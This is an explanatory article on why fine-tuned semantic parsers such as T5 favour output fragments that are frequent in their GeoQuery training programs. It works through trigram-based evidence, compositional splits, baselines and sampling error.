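# How fine-tuned language models favour frequent training outputs over correct but rare ones

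## Fine-tuned semantic parsers and the distribution of their training outputs

A language model trained to turn questions into database queries sometimes uses a relation that is common in its training data when the question calls for a rare one. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, described a model that was asked about the rivers flowing through a place and wrote a query for the rivers located there. They suggested that such models overfit to patterns in the training outputs that hold regardless of the question.

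### From a question to a program

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal program or query that a computer can execute. GeoQuery, the dataset from which the river example comes, holds 880 questions about the geography of the United States, each paired with a program. Researchers usually swap the place names for placeholders, so one of the questions reads "which states have cities named m0". Its gold output, the correct program recorded in the dataset, is

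`answer(intersection(state, loc_1(intersection(city, m0))))`

The program is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner `intersection` picks the city named m0, `loc_1` maps that city to the places that contain it, the outer `intersection` keeps only the states among those places, and `answer` returns them. A related symbol, `loc_2`, maps a place to the things inside it, so `intersection(river, loc_2(m0))` means the rivers in m0. A parser that confuses the two symbols can still produce a well-formed program with the wrong meaning. For the question about cities, the largest T5 model that Qiu and colleagues tested wrote `answer(intersection(state, loc_2(m0)))`, which means the states in m0. They scored by exact match, so an output counts as correct only if it is identical to the gold output.

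T5 is a family of pretrained models from Google, with sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It writes a program one token at a time (a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of one). For a question x and a program y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole program is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model has written `answer(intersection(state,`. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, appends the most probable one, and repeats the process without revising earlier tokens. This is greedy decoding, which Qiu and colleagues used for all their models. Each choice depends on both the question and the tokens already written. Even without the question, those tokens help predict the next one, because some symbols follow `state,` far more often than others.

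T5 learns very little about the output languages of semantic parsing from pretraining. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* that T5 was pretrained on natural language, while the outputs of these tasks are in artificial languages whose tokens have at most a loose connection to English words. T5's vocabulary even lacks the curly braces required by SPARQL, a common query language. A T5 parser therefore learns the structure of GeoQuery programs almost entirely from the few hundred examples in its training set.

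### The output prior

A parser ought to learn the conditional distribution p(y | x), the probability of each program given a particular question. The output prior is the distribution of outputs in the training data taken without regard to the inputs:

p(y) = Σₓ p(x) p(y | x)

The prior is what a person would learn from reading the training programs without their questions. Most whole programs are too specific to recur often, so the prior is easier to see in fragments. The simplest way is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens.

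Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, had already noticed errors that match such counts. For the question "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct output contains `intersection(major, river)`, but a fine-tuned T5-Base (220 million parameters) wrote `intersection(major, intersection(river, m0))`, adding a place that the question doesn't mention. The trigram `major , intersection` (the comma counts as a token) occurred 28 times in the training programs, and `major , river` never occurred. Of the model's 201 wrong predictions on the same test set, 52 first went wrong where the correct trigram was absent from the training programs. Shaw and colleagues took this as a sign that the part of the model that writes the output may have overfitted to the distribution of training programs. The evidence is suggestive, but a trigram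 absent from training would be hard for any learner, whether or not it favours frequent fragments.

The output prior helps a parser predict that programs open with `answer` and that brackets close, and Bayes' rule justifies combining a prior with the evidence in the question. The prior causes errors when it outweighs that evidence, so that the parser chooses a token that was frequent in training over the one the question supports.

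### Input shortcuts and the pretraining prior

Writers on language models often conflate the output prior with two other things, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ.

A shortcut is a regularity that predicts the answer on the training distribution but is not the rule the task requires. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys many of the familiar examples, which rely on cues in the input. In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, models tend to predict contradiction whenever the input contains a negation word such as "never" or "no". Such a model responds to the question, but to the wrong part of it. Following the output prior is also a shortcut, but it requires no cue in the input, because the same continuation gains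 probability after the same opening tokens for every question.

The pretraining prior consists of the probabilities that a model gives to token sequences because of its pretraining text. Du and colleagues summarise a study of GPT-2 and GPT-3 (1.5 to 175 billion parameters) on text classification and information extraction, with a few worked examples and no fine-tuning. The models favoured answers that were common in their pretraining corpus (common token bias) and answers that were frequent among the worked examples (majority label bias). Majority label bias resembles an output prior for a dataset of a few items. The two biases could conflict when a word is common in English but rare among the examples.

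The pretraining prior is easy to set aside for T5 on GeoQuery, since Qiu and colleagues judged such task-specific programs unlikely to occur in the pretraining data. This is harder for newer models. *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances* (2025) raises the concern that recent models may have been trained on GeoQuery itself, in which case frequencies in the dataset would affect both the pretraining prior and the prior learned in fine-tuning.

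Telling an input shortcut from the output prior is difficult even in a single, fully documented error. Shaw and colleagues report that T5-Base, asked "which state has the highest peak in the country", began its program with `answer(highest(`, whereas `highest` is nested much deeper in the gold output. The output prior could explain this error, since 83% of the occurrences of `highest` in the training programs came directly after `answer(`. But an input shortcut would produce the same error if the model had learned to open with `answer(highest(` whenever a question contains the word "highest", as this one does.

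### What each adaptation method changes

How strongly the training programs can shape a model depends on the method that adapts it to the task. Qiu and colleagues compared three.

Fine-tuning, as they use the term, updates all of the model's parameters. For each token in a training program, the procedure gives the model the question and the preceding gold tokens, then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Shaw and colleagues ran 3,000 updates on GeoQuery training sets of about 440 items, which is nearly seven passes through the data even with one item per update. With so few programs and so many parameters, a model has ample capacity to store the frequencies of output fragments, or entire programs.

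Prompt tuning leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a short sequence of input vectors placed before each question. Qiu and colleagues used 100 vectors in their experiments. These vectors are trained on the full training set, so the output prior can still have an effect, but only through them.

In-context learning involves no training. The model receives worked examples in its prompt, followed by the new question. Qiu and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, and filled up to 1,920 tokens of the prompt with examples. On GeoQuery, this came to between 43 and 59 examples on average when the selection used only the question. A retriever picked examples similar to the question, in one version by shared words. Because the examples are chosen to suit the question, the frequencies of programs in the prompt need not match those in the training set. For example,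 a question about rivers will tend to bring in programs about rivers. In-context learning does not change the model's prior from pretraining.

### Random and compositional splits

A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data will mostly fail to reveal reliance on the output prior. Du and colleagues write the usual assumption as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y). Under this assumption the output distributions also match, so a fragment that is rare in training is also rare in the test set. Suppose `loc_2` is the right continuation of some opening in 93 cases out of 100. A parser that always wrote `loc_2` there would score 93% on that continuation without using the question, but 0% on a test set made up of the other seven cases.

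Random splits also leave few errors to examine. GeoQuery's standard split has 600 training and 280 test items, and the fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 reached 92.9% on it, which leaves 20 mistakes. Qiu and colleagues manually examined a sample of the items that every model got wrong and estimated that 30% of the errors on this split came from ambiguous or inconsistent annotation or from output symbols that never appear in training. *FRASE* (2025) notes that the original split of LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of about 30,000 questions with SPARQL queries, allows similar question and query structures in the training and test sets, so models can benefit from reusing patterns directly.

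A compositional split tests combinations of familiar parts that are absent from training or rare in it. In a toy example with GeoQuery symbols, the training programs contain `longest(river)`, `largest(state)` and `count(state)`, and a test program contains `count(river)`. Both `count` and `river` appear in training, but never together, and writing `state` after `count`, which was correct in training, is wrong here.

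Researchers divide GeoQuery in several such ways. The template split groups programs by template (the program with its place names blanked out) and allows no template in both training and test. The length split trains on shorter items and tests on longer ones. The TMCD (target maximum compound divergence) split, which Shaw and colleagues introduced, makes the combinations of output symbols in training and test as different as possible while keeping the individual symbols familiar from training. It adapts an earlier method that only worked when rules had generated both the questions and the programs. Shaw and colleagues wanted to use questions written by people, so they compared only the programs.

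They define an atom as a single symbol, such as `river`, and a compound as a parent symbol together with its child symbols, such as `longest(river)`. The difference between the two sides is the compound divergence:

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is the (weighted) frequency of compound k in training and qₖ its frequency in the test set. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no compound in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it does. If a compound makes up 10% of the test distribution but only 0.1% of the training distribution, its term in the sum is still 63% of what it would be if it made up 10% of both, but the term is zero if the compound never occurs in training.

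The procedure starts from a random split and swaps items between the two sides until every atom appears at least once in training. It then swaps pairs that raise D without breaking that condition until it finds no more, which gives only an approximate maximum of D.

Shaw and colleagues give the following figures for GeoQuery, with accuracy for fine-tuned T5-Base:

| Split | Test items with an atom unseen in training | Compound divergence | Accuracy |
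|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3% | 0.03 | 92.9% |
| Random | 1.4% | 0.03 | 91.1% |
| Template | 0.9% | 0.07 | 87.0% |
| Length | 4.3% | 0.17 | 39.1% |
| TMCD | 0% | 0.19 | 54.3% |

The compositional splits have smaller training sets than the standard one, but this cannot account for much of the drop, since the template and TMCD splits have practically the same number of training items and their scores differ by more than 30 points. A divergence of 0.19 implies that at least 79% of the compounds in the test programs, by weight, occur somewhere in training. But a program contains several compounds, and one wrong combination is enough to fail it under exact match.

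These results do not show that the output prior causes the drop. In 53% of T5-Base's errors on the TMCD split, the gold output contained an atom that appears in only one training example, so lack of exposure is a serious alternative explanation. The size of the drop also doesn't indicate how often the bias would do harm in ordinary use, because the split is designed to make training combinations a poor guide to test combinations.

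The 2022 experiments used three template splits, three TMCD splits and one length split. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) produced the template and TMCD splits with different random seeds. Each split has about 440 training, 110 development and 330 test items. With 330 test items and an accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone is about 2.7 points either way. The choice of seed matters much more, as the fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 62.4%, 60.9% and 79.4% on the three TMCD splits. Some later work averages over the variants for this reason, while *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) reports each split separately.

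In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024 on GeoQuery. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% on a template split and 43.2% on a length split, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 73.7% and 28.2%. These scores are not directly comparable with T5's because their version of the data uses a different notation from the one above. When the models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure familiar from training. *CompoST* (2025) reports a related failure on SPARQL queries. Its fine-tuned models had trouble combining the entities, properties and elementary phrases in the test questions, even though the training data included all of them.

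## Measuring the bias in errors with a trigram model

Shaw and colleagues counted how often the correct trigram was missing from the training programs, but this count does not cover what the parser wrote instead. Qiu and colleagues compared each wrong program with the gold program. They suspected that fine-tuned models rely too heavily on the output prior. If so, the wrong programs should consist of fragments that are more common in training than those in the gold programs. To test this, they built a simple language model of the training programs and used it to score the parsers' errors.

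### Counting, smoothing and scoring

Qiu and colleagues took the training set of one split, such as the 440 items of the first TMCD split (TMCD1), discarded the questions and fitted a trigram model to the programs. A trigram model is a language model that uses counts to predict each token from the two before it. With brackets and commas included, `answer ( intersection ( river , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) )` has 12 tokens and 10 trigrams, from `answer ( intersection` to `) ) )`.

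Raw counts give a probability of zero to any trigram that never occurs in training, and the gold outputs of a compositional split are likely to contain some. Qiu and colleagues therefore used add-1 smoothing, which adds one to every count. The standard formula is

P(w | u, v) = (C(u, v, w) + 1) / (C(u, v) + |V|)

Here u and v are two consecutive tokens, and w is a candidate for the next token. C(u, v, w) is the number of times the sequence u, v, w occurs in the training programs, C(u, v) is the number of times the sequence u, v occurs followed by any token, and |V| is the number of distinct tokens in the vocabulary V. Since each of the |V| possible next tokens gains one count, the denominator must grow by |V| for the probabilities to sum to one.

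Qiu and colleagues scored each program by averaging the probability of each token given the two before it. They then compared the average score of the models' predictions with that of the gold outputs. A correct prediction is identical to its gold output and gets the same score, so any gap between the averages comes from the errors.

Averaging per token matters because errors can change the length of a program. For the question "how long is the longest river in the m0", a fine-tuned T5-Base left out the symbol `len`, so its program returned the river instead of its length. Each extra token multiplies a program's total probability by a number below one, so comparing totals would tend to favour shorter programs whatever they contained. An average per token removes most of this effect. Qiu and colleagues also excluded the length split from the comparison because they had analysed length errors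 separately. On that split, predictions were on average shorter than the gold outputs.

### The river error

Their example comes from TMCD1. For the question "what river flows through m0", the gold output is

`answer ( intersection ( river , traverse_2 ( m0 ) ) )`

where `traverse_2` maps a place to the things that pass through it. The fine-tuned T5-11B wrote

`answer ( intersection ( river , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) )`

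which asks for the rivers located in m0. The two programs are the same up to the comma after `river`. In the training programs, Qiu and colleagues found `river , loc_2` 51 times and `river , traverse_2` 4 times.

Smoothing turns these counts into 52 and 5. Both symbols follow the same two tokens, so their probabilities have the same denominator, and it cancels:

P(loc_2 | river , ) / P(traverse_2 | river , ) = (51 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 10.4

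The ratio is 10.4 to 1 for any vocabulary size, but the probabilities depend on the size, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose that only these two symbols ever followed `river ,` in training, so that C(river , ) is 55. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, `loc_2` would have a probability of 0.495 and `traverse_2` a probability of 0.048. With 500 tokens, the probabilities would be 0.094 and 0.009.

The wrong symbol affects three terms of the average, as the last token of `river , loc_2`, the middle token of `, loc_2 (` and the first token of `loc_2 ( m0`. The vocabulary size does not cancel in the last two, because the tokens before the predicted one differ between the two programs. An opening bracket is practically certain after either `loc_2` or `traverse_2`, but its smoothed probability is higher after the more frequent symbol. If a symbol followed a comma n times in training, with a bracket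 after it every time, the bracket gets a probability of (n + 1) / (n + |V|). For a vocabulary of 50 tokens, this is 0.515 when n is 51 and only 0.093 when n is 4. Add-1 smoothing therefore penalises the rare symbol again, even when the token after it is easy to predict.

### Scoring two whole programs on an invented corpus

A small example shows how these pieces add up. The following four training programs are invented, although their symbols come from GeoQuery:

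```
answer ( intersection ( river , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) )
answer ( longest ( intersection ( river , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) ) )
answer ( count ( intersection ( river , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) ) )
answer ( longest ( intersection ( river , traverse_2 ( m0 ) ) ) )
```

They contain 11 distinct tokens, so |V| is 11. The two programs to score come from the river error. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out markers for the start and end of a program and starts scoring at the third token.

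Seven of the ten trigrams are common to both programs. For instance, `( intersection` occurs four times in the corpus and an opening bracket follows it each time, so the bracket has a probability of (4 + 1) / (4 + 11), or 0.333. The probabilities of these seven add up to 2.244. The other three trigrams differ, and X stands for `loc_2` or `traverse_2` in the table:

| | Wrong program (`loc_2`) | Gold output (`traverse_2`) |
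|---|---|---|
| `river , X` | 4/15 = 0.267 | 2/15 = 0.133 |
| `, X (` | 4/14 = 0.286 | 2/12 = 0.167 |
| `X ( m0` | 4/14 = 0.286 | 2/12 = 0.167 |
| Sum over the seven common trigrams | 2.244 | 2.244 |
| Mean probability | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.215 | −1.392 |

The wrong program has the higher score on both means. The table gives both because it is unclear which one Qiu and colleagues used. They call their score the "average token likelihood", which could mean an average of probabilities or of log-probabilities. They don't specify which, and the only code repository they link to is one from Microsoft for generating a different dataset. Work on language models more often uses the mean of the logs. For example, perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability. The use of smoothing is also weak evidence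 for logs, because a single zero probability would make the mean of the logs minus infinity but would only lower a mean of probabilities.

The mean probability and the mean log-probability can rank two programs differently. Suppose one program has two scored tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and another has two with probabilities of 0.4 each. The first has a higher mean probability (0.455 against 0.4) but a much lower mean log-probability, equivalent to about 0.095 per token against 0.4. A gold output that contains one rare combination among many predictable brackets resembles the first program, so the mean log-probability would penalise it more. For a single wrong symbol, as in the river error, the two means will usually give the same ranking, but the size of the gap depends on which mean is used.

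Smoothing can also widen the gap. In the invented corpus, the wrong program as a whole is 5.9 times as probable as the gold output. Without smoothing it would be only 3 times as probable, because `loc_2` follows `river ,` three times and `traverse_2` once, and `( m0` always follows both symbols. The rest of the gap comes from the penalty described above. The size of this penalty for the real GeoQuery programs depends on the vocabulary size and on counts that the paper doesn't give. Fu and Liu later used a variant without smoothing, which averages the training frequencies of the trigrams that occur in a wrong output but not in the gold output.

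### What Qiu and colleagues found

The river error was typical of its split. In 72% of the errors that the fine-tuned T5-11B made on TMCD1, the predicted trigram was more frequent in the training programs than the correct one. This figure uses raw counts, so neither the smoothing nor the choice of mean affects it. The paper doesn't define exactly which trigrams it compares when two programs differ in several places, but the river example suggests the trigrams that end at the first wrong token. That choice is sensible because the programs are identical up to that token, so both trigrams begin with the same two tokens. After that token, the programs may no longer line up, which makes it unclear which trigrams correspond.

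The remaining 28% includes errors where the correct trigram was more frequent and any ties, such as errors where neither trigram occurs in training. The sample is also small. T5-11B scored 62.4% on TMCD1, which means 124 errors in 330 test items, and 72% of those would be about 89. The number is smaller if the count instead covers the 110 development items, which Qiu and colleagues used to compare likelihoods. They trained each model only once per split because of the cost, so the figure comes from a single run of one model. A high percentage is also easier to reach on a split whose test programs contain many rare combinations.

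The comparison of whole outputs is broader, covering the template and TMCD splits of GeoQuery and all three ways of adapting a model. Wrong predictions tended to have a higher average likelihood under the trigram model than the gold outputs. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models were overfitting to such shallow statistics "to some degree", with differences between model sizes and adaptation methods.

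The two results support each other because they have different weaknesses. The 72% figure ignores how much more frequent the predicted trigram was, so 5 occurrences against 4 count the same as 51 against 4. It also covers only one model on one split. The average likelihood accounts for the size of the difference and extends to other models, but it is distorted by smoothing and averages the decisive choice with the brackets and symbols around it. In the river error, the decisive ratio is 10.4 to 1, but seven of the program's ten trigrams contribute nothing to the difference.

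### Why a model without the questions suits the purpose

The trigram model is fitted only to outputs and has no access to the question. It would be useless for translating questions into programs, because it would give the same answer to every question. It suits this test because the hypothesis is about the output prior, and the model cannot represent anything else. When it gives `loc_2` a higher probability than `traverse_2`, the words "flows through" in the question have not affected the result.

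Scoring the errors with T5-11B itself would be much less informative, because under greedy decoding the parser will nearly always assign a higher probability to its prediction than to the gold output. This would be true whether the error came from the output prior, a misleading word in the question, or no systematic cause.

The counts also exclude the pretraining prior. With a pretrained neural language model, a wrong program could score high because of the text the model was pretrained on rather than the training programs.

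Bayes' rule shows what the ratio of 10.4 means for a parser. After the tokens `answer ( intersection ( river ,`, the odds between the two symbols given the question x are

P(loc_2 | x, prefix) / P(traverse_2 | x, prefix) = [P(x | prefix, loc_2) / P(x | prefix, traverse_2)] × [P(loc_2 | prefix) / P(traverse_2 | prefix)]

where the prefix is the program so far. The last fraction is the prior odds, and the trigram model estimates them at 10.4 to 1 in favour of `loc_2`. A parser that combined the two sources correctly would therefore write `traverse_2` only if the question were more than 10.4 times as probable with `traverse_2` as with `loc_2`. For someone who knows English, "flows through" easily provides that much evidence. A parser that has seen `river , traverse_2` in only four places has had little opportunity to learn how strong the evidence is. The equation thus allows for two explanations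 of the error, too much weight on the prior or too weak a reading of the question, and the trigram counts alone cannot separate them.

### Longer n-grams, neural models and trees

A trigram model is a crude estimate of the output prior. Because brackets and commas count as tokens, a trigram often covers only two program symbols, and `, loc_2 (` covers just one. A longer window would include more context. In the river programs, five tokens are enough to cover both `intersection` and `loc_2`.

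A longer window makes the counts sparse. In the invented corpus, `traverse_2` occurs once after `river ,`. With a window of seven tokens, the context becomes `answer ( intersection ( river ,`, which occurs only in the first program and is never followed by `traverse_2`. The one occurrence of `traverse_2` after `river ,` no longer counts because the intersection there is nested inside `longest`. When a context doesn't occur in training at all, add-1 smoothing gives every token the same probability, 1/|V|, so the model cannot distinguish the wrong symbol from the right one. This would happen often with 440 training programs. Using a window as long as the program amounts to checking whether the whole output occurs in training. Qiu and colleagues measured that separately on GeoQuery's compositional splits, where a prediction identical to a training program is an error because it involves no new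 combination.

A neural model trained on the outputs alone could capture patterns that span more than a few tokens, such as whether the brackets balance. The trigram model does not track how many brackets are open. Adding an extra closing bracket to the wrong program in the invented example raises its mean probability from 0.308 to 0.321, because `) ) )` is a very common trigram. Evidence from English suggests that the difference between neural and n-gram models can be large. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence had the lower perplexity. Transformers, the type of neural network behind T5, did better than chance after training on only 10 million words. Models based on 5-grams had low accuracy overall even with 100 million words, and did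 significantly worse than chance on some kinds of sentence.

GeoQuery has only a tiny fraction of that amount of text, so a neural model trained on its programs might memorise them instead of learning their structure. But a neural model could treat `loc_2` and `traverse_2` as similar symbols, whereas a count-based model treats any two symbols as unrelated. The neural model's estimate of the prior might then be closer to what a neural parser learns from the same programs. It would also be harder to check, because its probabilities depend on its architecture, initial weights and length of training, while anyone with the dataset can verify the counts of 51 and 4 by hand. A parser may well follow patterns in the outputs that span more than three tokens, which the trigram model would miss.

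One can also count pairs of symbols in the program's tree instead of trigrams, since the order of the tokens reflects the tree imperfectly. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, dropped the brackets and commas and used pairs of neighbours in the tree, either a parent and its child or two consecutive children of the same parent. In the gold output of the river question, `traverse_2` forms three such pairs, with its parent `intersection`, its child `m0` and its sibling `river`. The trigrams `traverse_2 ( m0` and `river , traverse_2` capture the last two, but no trigram captures the link to `intersection`. Trigrams also miss the link between two siblings whenever the first has arguments of its own. In the made-up fragment `intersection ( longest ( river ) , loc_2 ( m0 ) )`, the trigram that ends in `loc_2` is `) , loc_2`, which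 contains no other program symbol.

Bogin and colleagues tested whether such pairs could predict which test items are hard. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of BART, a similar pretrained model, on compositional splits of five datasets, and labelled each test item by whether most of the four models got it right. Their rule rates an item as hard if its program contains a pair that is absent from training and unlike any pair that is present. They measured the rule's success by AUC, the percentage chance that it rates a randomly chosen solved item as easier than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 50. With tree pairs, the rule scored between 67.9 and 93.3, depending on the dataset. With pairs of consecutive tokens, it did worse on every dataset, scoring between 52.4 and 88.5. Parent-child pairs contributed more than sibling pairs, which is unfavourable to trigrams because a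 trigram links a parent only to its first child.

These results are a good reason to try a tree-based version of the measure, but they don't show that it would work better. Bogin and colleagues recorded whether a pair occurs in training, whereas the output prior concerns how often it occurs. They also predicted where parsers fail, not what they output when they fail, and they didn't use GeoQuery. Trigram counts are sufficient for the river error, because the two competing symbols directly follow the same two tokens.

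## What the trigram evidence can and cannot show

Qiu and colleagues found that the models' errors were made of common fragments, and inferred that the models rely on the output prior. But a model with no preference for common fragments would produce the same pattern on a test set whose correct outputs are mostly made of rare ones.

### The missing baseline

A model with no bias towards frequent symbols can still make most of its errors in their favour. Suppose that each of 100 test items requires a choice between two symbols, one frequent at that point in the training programs and the other rare. The rare symbol is correct in 72 items and the frequent one in 28. If the model picks the wrong symbol 25% of the time, whichever is correct, it writes the frequent symbol by mistake 18 times and the rare symbol by mistake 7 times. So 18 of its 25 errors, or 72%, favour the frequent symbol, the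 same share that Qiu and colleagues reported for T5-11B on TMCD1.

The example is invented, and neither it nor the calculations below come from Qiu and colleagues. In general, let r be the share of items where the rare symbol is correct, a the error rate on those items, and b the error rate on the others. Then

errors towards the frequent symbol / errors towards the rare symbol = [r / (1 − r)] × [a / b]

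The bias is a/b, which is 1 for a model that confuses the symbols evenly. A share of 72% fixes the left side at 72/28, or 2.57, if one ignores ties. What this implies about the bias depends entirely on r:

| Items where the rare symbol is correct (r) | Bias implied by a share of 72% (a/b) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.57 |
| 60% | 1.71 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.29 |

In the last two rows, the same 72% would mean that the model favoured rare symbols.

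Qiu and colleagues don't report r for TMCD1, but it is probably well above half, because TMCD splits tend to keep the test set's combinations out of the training set. The errors that Shaw and colleagues examined on their own TMCD split also suggest this. In 26% of them, the correct trigram never occurred in training. A predicted trigram can't be less frequent than one that never occurred, so such an error either supports the hypothesis or counts as a tie. If TMCD1 had the same proportion and all of these errors counted as support, the share of supporting errors among the rest would be 46 out of 74, or 62%. This is only a rough indication, since Shaw and colleagues used a smaller model and a different split.

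The 72% figure rules out a model that picks its wrong symbols at random from the whole vocabulary. Most symbols presumably never follow `river ,` in training, so such a model would rarely pick one more frequent there than the correct symbol. But a fine-tuned parser has learned which symbols can follow which, so the fairer baseline is a parser that is equally likely to pick any plausible wrong symbol. The 72% may be no higher than that baseline.

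Comparing average likelihoods has the same problem. Suppose the frequent symbol in the invented example is 10.4 times as probable as the rare one, as in the river error. The log-probability of the deciding token is then 2.34 higher than in the gold output for 18 errors and 2.34 lower for the other 7, so the errors score 1.03 higher on average, again without any bias. The effect should be weaker on template splits because their compound divergence is much lower.

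A direct test would compare a with b. For the river error, this would mean collecting every test item whose gold program has `loc_2` or `traverse_2` after `river ,` and comparing how often the model writes `loc_2` when `traverse_2` is correct with how often it does the reverse. Both rates are 25% in the invented example. A model that followed the output prior might instead make 24 errors on the 72 items (33%) and 1 on the 28 (4%), with the same total of 25 errors.

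This test needs a fair number of items where the frequent symbol is correct, and a TMCD split tends to have few of them. With groups of 72 and 28 items and error rates near 25%, the difference between the two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the test would need to pool many pairs of symbols. Computing r is an easier first step because it requires the training and test programs but no model.

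### Sampling error

The 72% rests on 124 errors if it refers to the test items, but on only about 41 if it refers to the development items and T5-11B was equally accurate on them. Qiu and colleagues don't state which they mean. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p among n errors is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.72, this gives 14 points with 41 errors and 8 points with 124. Rounding is weak evidence that the 72% comes from the test items, because 89 out of 124 rounds to 72% and no whole number out of 41 does. But the accuracy on the development items may not be exactly 62.4%, so the number of errors there could differ slightly from 41, and 28 out of 39 or 31 out of 43 would also round to 72%.

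The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which is only approximate for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known accuracies. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which adjusts the formula for small samples. For the 72%, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 83% with 41 errors and from 63% to 79% with 124.

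A model that confuses symbols evenly would score r, not 50%, so the fact that both intervals exclude 50% does not establish a bias. If r were 60%, only the larger sample would be enough to detect one, and if r were 72%, neither would be.

These intervals also assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for GeoQuery. Shaw and colleagues mention that its training set has fewer than 500 unique examples, although the standard one has 600 items. Identical test questions always get the same output under greedy decoding, and questions that differ only in wording are likely to fail in the same way. If the 124 errors came in groups of four, and the errors in each group always favoured the same side, they would count as only 31 independent errors and the margin would grow from 8 points to 16. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error formula for clustered data, but Bowyer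 and colleagues found that it also produces intervals that are too narrow in small samples. None of these margins cover the variation between training runs.

### The prior as cause or fallback

Even if a fair test showed T5-11B replacing rare symbols with frequent ones more often than the reverse, the prior may have outweighed what the model had learned about "flows through", or the model may never have learned what the phrase maps to. If it never learned the mapping, the prior would explain why it wrote `loc_2` in particular, but not why it failed to write `traverse_2`.

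With greedy decoding, a model that has only matched the trigram counts can produce the same output as one that has learned more about the phrase. If only `loc_2` and `traverse_2` ever followed `river ,` in training, a model that only matched the counts would give `loc_2` a probability of 93% and write it every time. A model that had learned a good deal about the phrase, but still gave `loc_2` a probability of 55%, would do the same.

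Neural networks do fall back on label frequencies in other tasks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs differed more from the training data, the predictions of image and text models tended to move towards the best single guess that can be made without seeing the input. For a classifier trained to give the correct label a high probability, that guess is the distribution of labels in the training data. In small image networks, Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals. The output then depended mostly on constants in the network, which closely matched the best guess made without seeing the input.

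A parser chooses each token much as a classifier chooses a label, so a similar fallback is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Only one of Kang and colleagues' eight datasets contained text, and none required a model to generate a sequence. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. The question "what river flows through m0" is also unfamiliar in a different way from a distorted photograph, since all its words are ordinary English and only the combination of output symbols is rare.

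It is also unclear how much opportunity the model had to learn. The count of 4 covers only cases where `traverse_2` directly follows `river ,`, and Qiu and colleagues don't give its total count. If `traverse_2` is common elsewhere in the training programs, the model had plenty of opportunity to learn the phrase, and the fallback explanation is less likely. A fallback looks more likely for the errors that Shaw and colleagues examined, since over half involved a symbol that appears in only one training example.

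Some errors may instead be due to the dataset. After checking manually, Qiu and colleagues estimated the share of such errors at about 15% on GeoQuery's compositional splits, half their estimate for the standard split. When annotators used two programs for the same kind of question, a model can sensibly guess the more common one, but a wrong guess would still count towards the 72%.

The model's probabilities would help separate the two explanations. One could compare the probability of `traverse_2` after `answer ( intersection ( river ,` for questions containing "flows through" and questions containing "located in". If "flows through" raised the probability from 7% to 45%, the model would have learned something about the phrase, and the prior would be a large part of the problem. If the probability stayed at 7%, the model would have learned nothing from the phrase, and weakening the prior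 would not teach it the difference.

### Unseen structures as a rival explanation

Bogin and colleagues predicted hard items using an account of compositional errors that does not involve frequency. They expected a program to be hard if it contained a structure that was absent from training and unlike any that was present. They tested pairs of neighbours in the program's tree and connected groups of up to four symbols, and they call all of these local structures.

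Their decision rule gives each program an easiness score between 0 and 1:

easiness = minₛ maxₜ sim(s, t)

Here s ranges over the local structures in the test program and t over those in the training programs. The rule matches each s with the most similar t, and the lowest of these similarities determines the score. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. If two structures have the same shape and differ in one symbol, their similarity depends on how much the two symbols' parents, children and siblings in training overlap. For example, `exists` and `most` have the same parents but only one of two children in common, so the overlaps are 100% and 50% and the similarity is 0.75. All other pairs of structures have a similarity of 0.

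Bogin and colleagues tested the rule on several datasets, using the best structure size for each. The AUC was 93.3 on COVR (generated questions and statements about objects in images), 91.0 and 78.4 on two versions of Overnight (questions on several topics, generated in one version and paraphrased by people in the other), 81.6 on Schema2QA (generated questions about people) and 81.4 on ATIS (questions about flights written by people). A rule based on program length did no better than guessing. The lower scores on questions written by people are unsurprising, because the rule does not use the question and so cannot detect difficulties such as ambiguous wording.

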